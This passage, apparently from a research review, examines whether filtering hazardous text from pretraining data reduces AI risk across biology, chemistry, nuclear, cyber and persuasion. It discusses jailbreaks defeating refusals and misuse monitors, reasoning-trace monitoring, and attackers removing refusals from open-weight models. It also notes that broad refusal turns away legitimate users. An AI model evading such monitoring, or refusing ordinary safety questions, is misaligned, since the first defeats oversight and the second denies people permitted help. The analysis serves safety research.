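*DETER* measures the effect on a neighbouring subject more directly, using the loss on exam questions, which rises as the correct answers become less probable. At every model size, document filtering raised the loss on biology questions by between a quarter and about a third as much as it raised the loss on medical questions. Filtering did not separate the two subjects more cleanly in larger models, at least up to a billion parameters.

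Rathi and Radford suggest one answer to the breadth objection, which is to give the public a filtered model and vetted users a version with the text restored. Roland and colleagues tested a version of this. They trained a model on general text, then added small adapters trained on each specialist subject. Its results were close to those of separately filtered models, and it took no more compute to train than a single ordinary model. Performance generally fell when they switched on several adapters at once, which matters for a scientist who needs both virology and cybersecurity. The modules that Roland and colleagues designed themselves could be combined without that loss.

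A second objection is that search tools make filtering redundant. If a model can look up what the filter removed, the developer needs the model to refuse, or needs software that monitors for misuse. If either safeguard worked well enough to stop a model with search tools, the developer would hardly need the filter.

The argument is sound if those safeguards are reliable, but jailbreaks regularly defeat them. Filtering can still help when the safeguards are imperfect. Rathi and Radford argue that a filtered model would have to reason at length about a subject it does not know, and its written reasoning would give monitoring software much more evidence of what the user wants. An unfiltered model might give a dangerous answer in two sentences. Their argument assumes that the model writes out its reasoning and that somebody monitors it, so it does not apply to a model running on the attacker's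 own computer.

The redundancy objection is much weaker for open-weight models, because an attacker can remove the refusals and avoid the monitoring. The attacker can still connect a filtered model to a search engine, but the model will lack the background knowledge an unfiltered model would use to interpret the papers it reads. How much this slows the attacker depends on how capable the model is, and cannot be determined from multiple-choice tests on models with 6.9 billion parameters.

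### How the hazards differ

The question of refusal also applies to other hazards, but text about them is distributed differently in a corpus. The middle columns of this table are rough judgements because no study has measured the overlap across all five hazards.

| Hazard | Where the relevant text appears | Useful skills that share it | Evidence from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mostly research papers, with fragments in textbooks and news | Medicine, vaccine research | Low test scores in EleutherAI's filtered models |
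| Chemistry | Papers, patents, textbooks and safety advice | Drug development, industry, school science | Only as part of Anthropic's pooled score |
| Nuclear | Specialist physics papers and technical reports | Power generation, radiotherapy | Part of the average from Roland and colleagues |
| Cyber | Security papers, but also code, manuals and bug reports | Programming, running computer systems | Part of the same average |
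| Persuasion | Nearly everywhere | Teaching, selling, campaigning | None in the filtering studies |

A filter can remove most of the text about a hazard if that text is rare and uses its own vocabulary, and questions about the hazard will then look unfamiliar to the model. But if the text also teaches a useful skill, a model that refuses unfamiliar questions will turn away people with good reasons to ask.

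Nuclear physics has a distinctive vocabulary. Roland and colleagues measured how much harder each word in a sentence about nuclear fission became to predict when the model lacked the nuclear papers. Technical terms such as "fission" and "scission" accounted for most of the increase, and ordinary words were barely affected. A filtered model might therefore easily learn to refuse questions about the subject. Learning to refuse a question about weapon design while still explaining how a power station shuts down might be much harder, since a filter on nuclear papers removes text on both.

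The Anthropic team covered several kinds of weapon but published only one combined fall in accuracy, 2.9 points, so the result cannot show whether filtering works for chemistry. If half the questions were about chemistry, for example, the same average could come from a 2.9-point fall in both halves, or from no fall in chemistry and a 5.8-point fall in the other half. The team did not report refusals for any of the hazards.

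Chemical safety advice is hard to handle with either filtering or refusal because it describes hazards in order to prevent them. For example, a classifier might remove warnings about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, along with more dangerous text. A model trained to refuse the subject would then refuse to help someone who wanted to clean a bathroom safely, and a model with no refusal training might give that person a confident wrong answer.

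### Why the results do not carry over to hacking

Roland and colleagues include cybersecurity in their scaling trend, but they measured it by how well models predicted research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. They did not test whether the models could break into computer systems, so the trend does not show that a developer can filter hacking ability out of a model.

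The general training text contained a great deal of relevant material. The 800-million-parameter models trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, 60 times as much text as the security papers. Finding a weakness in a program depends heavily on understanding what the program does, which a model can learn from ordinary code. A model trained without the papers may know fewer names for attacks but still be able to spot the mistakes that make them possible.

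Security writing also has a less distinctive vocabulary than nuclear physics. In the researchers' example sentence from a security paper, the words that became harder to predict included "attack", "misclassify" and "instances", all of which appear in other kinds of text. They chose the sentences as illustrations, so the contrast only suggests that unfamiliar words would be a weak signal for refusing hacking requests. The medical experiment also suggests this, since loss masking let the model read medical words and did not raise refusals.

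Selective refusal would be even harder. Two users might send a model the same program and ask it to find a security flaw, one to fix it and the other to exploit it. Most of the work is the same, and the requests may differ only in the last sentence. A developer who wants the model to help the first user cannot train it to refuse the whole subject. Token Inoculation had this difficulty in Lee and colleagues' cybersecurity test, where it made the model's answers to ordinary security questions somewhat worse.

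Imperfect labels would probably do more damage in a subject spread this widely. Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by hiding half of them in the training data for all four specialist subjects, using models of 400 million parameters. The filter treated unlabelled text as general, so the models trained on much of what it should have removed. The average compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.85, so the models had lost little ability in them. Their modular method did better, at 0.60. They suggest that once a module has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the module instead of the rest of the model. That could help with a hazard that is hard to label, but they have not confirmed the explanation.

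### Persuasion

Persuasion differs even more from the hazard tested in the biothreat experiments. A model can learn it from advertisements, sermons, legal arguments and letters between friends, so a filter that removed persuasive text would remove much of the corpus. A developer could remove specialist material, such as manuals for running scams, but the model would still know how to write a moving appeal.

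A charity's letter asking for donations and a fraudster's may be identical apart from who receives the money. Refusal therefore has to depend on the user's purpose or on the letter's false claims. Neither is a subject that could be unfamiliar to a model, so Rathi and Radford's explanation for the medical result would not apply.

The toxicity studies are a closer guide to persuasion, since abuse also draws on language found throughout the training data. In those studies, filtering sometimes made models worse at recognising harmful text or at continuing to refuse after further training. Persuasion would probably count as propensity rather than knowledge under O'Brien and colleagues' distinction. But the toxicity studies tested crude abuse and openly harmful requests, which are easier to recognise than a well-written lie.
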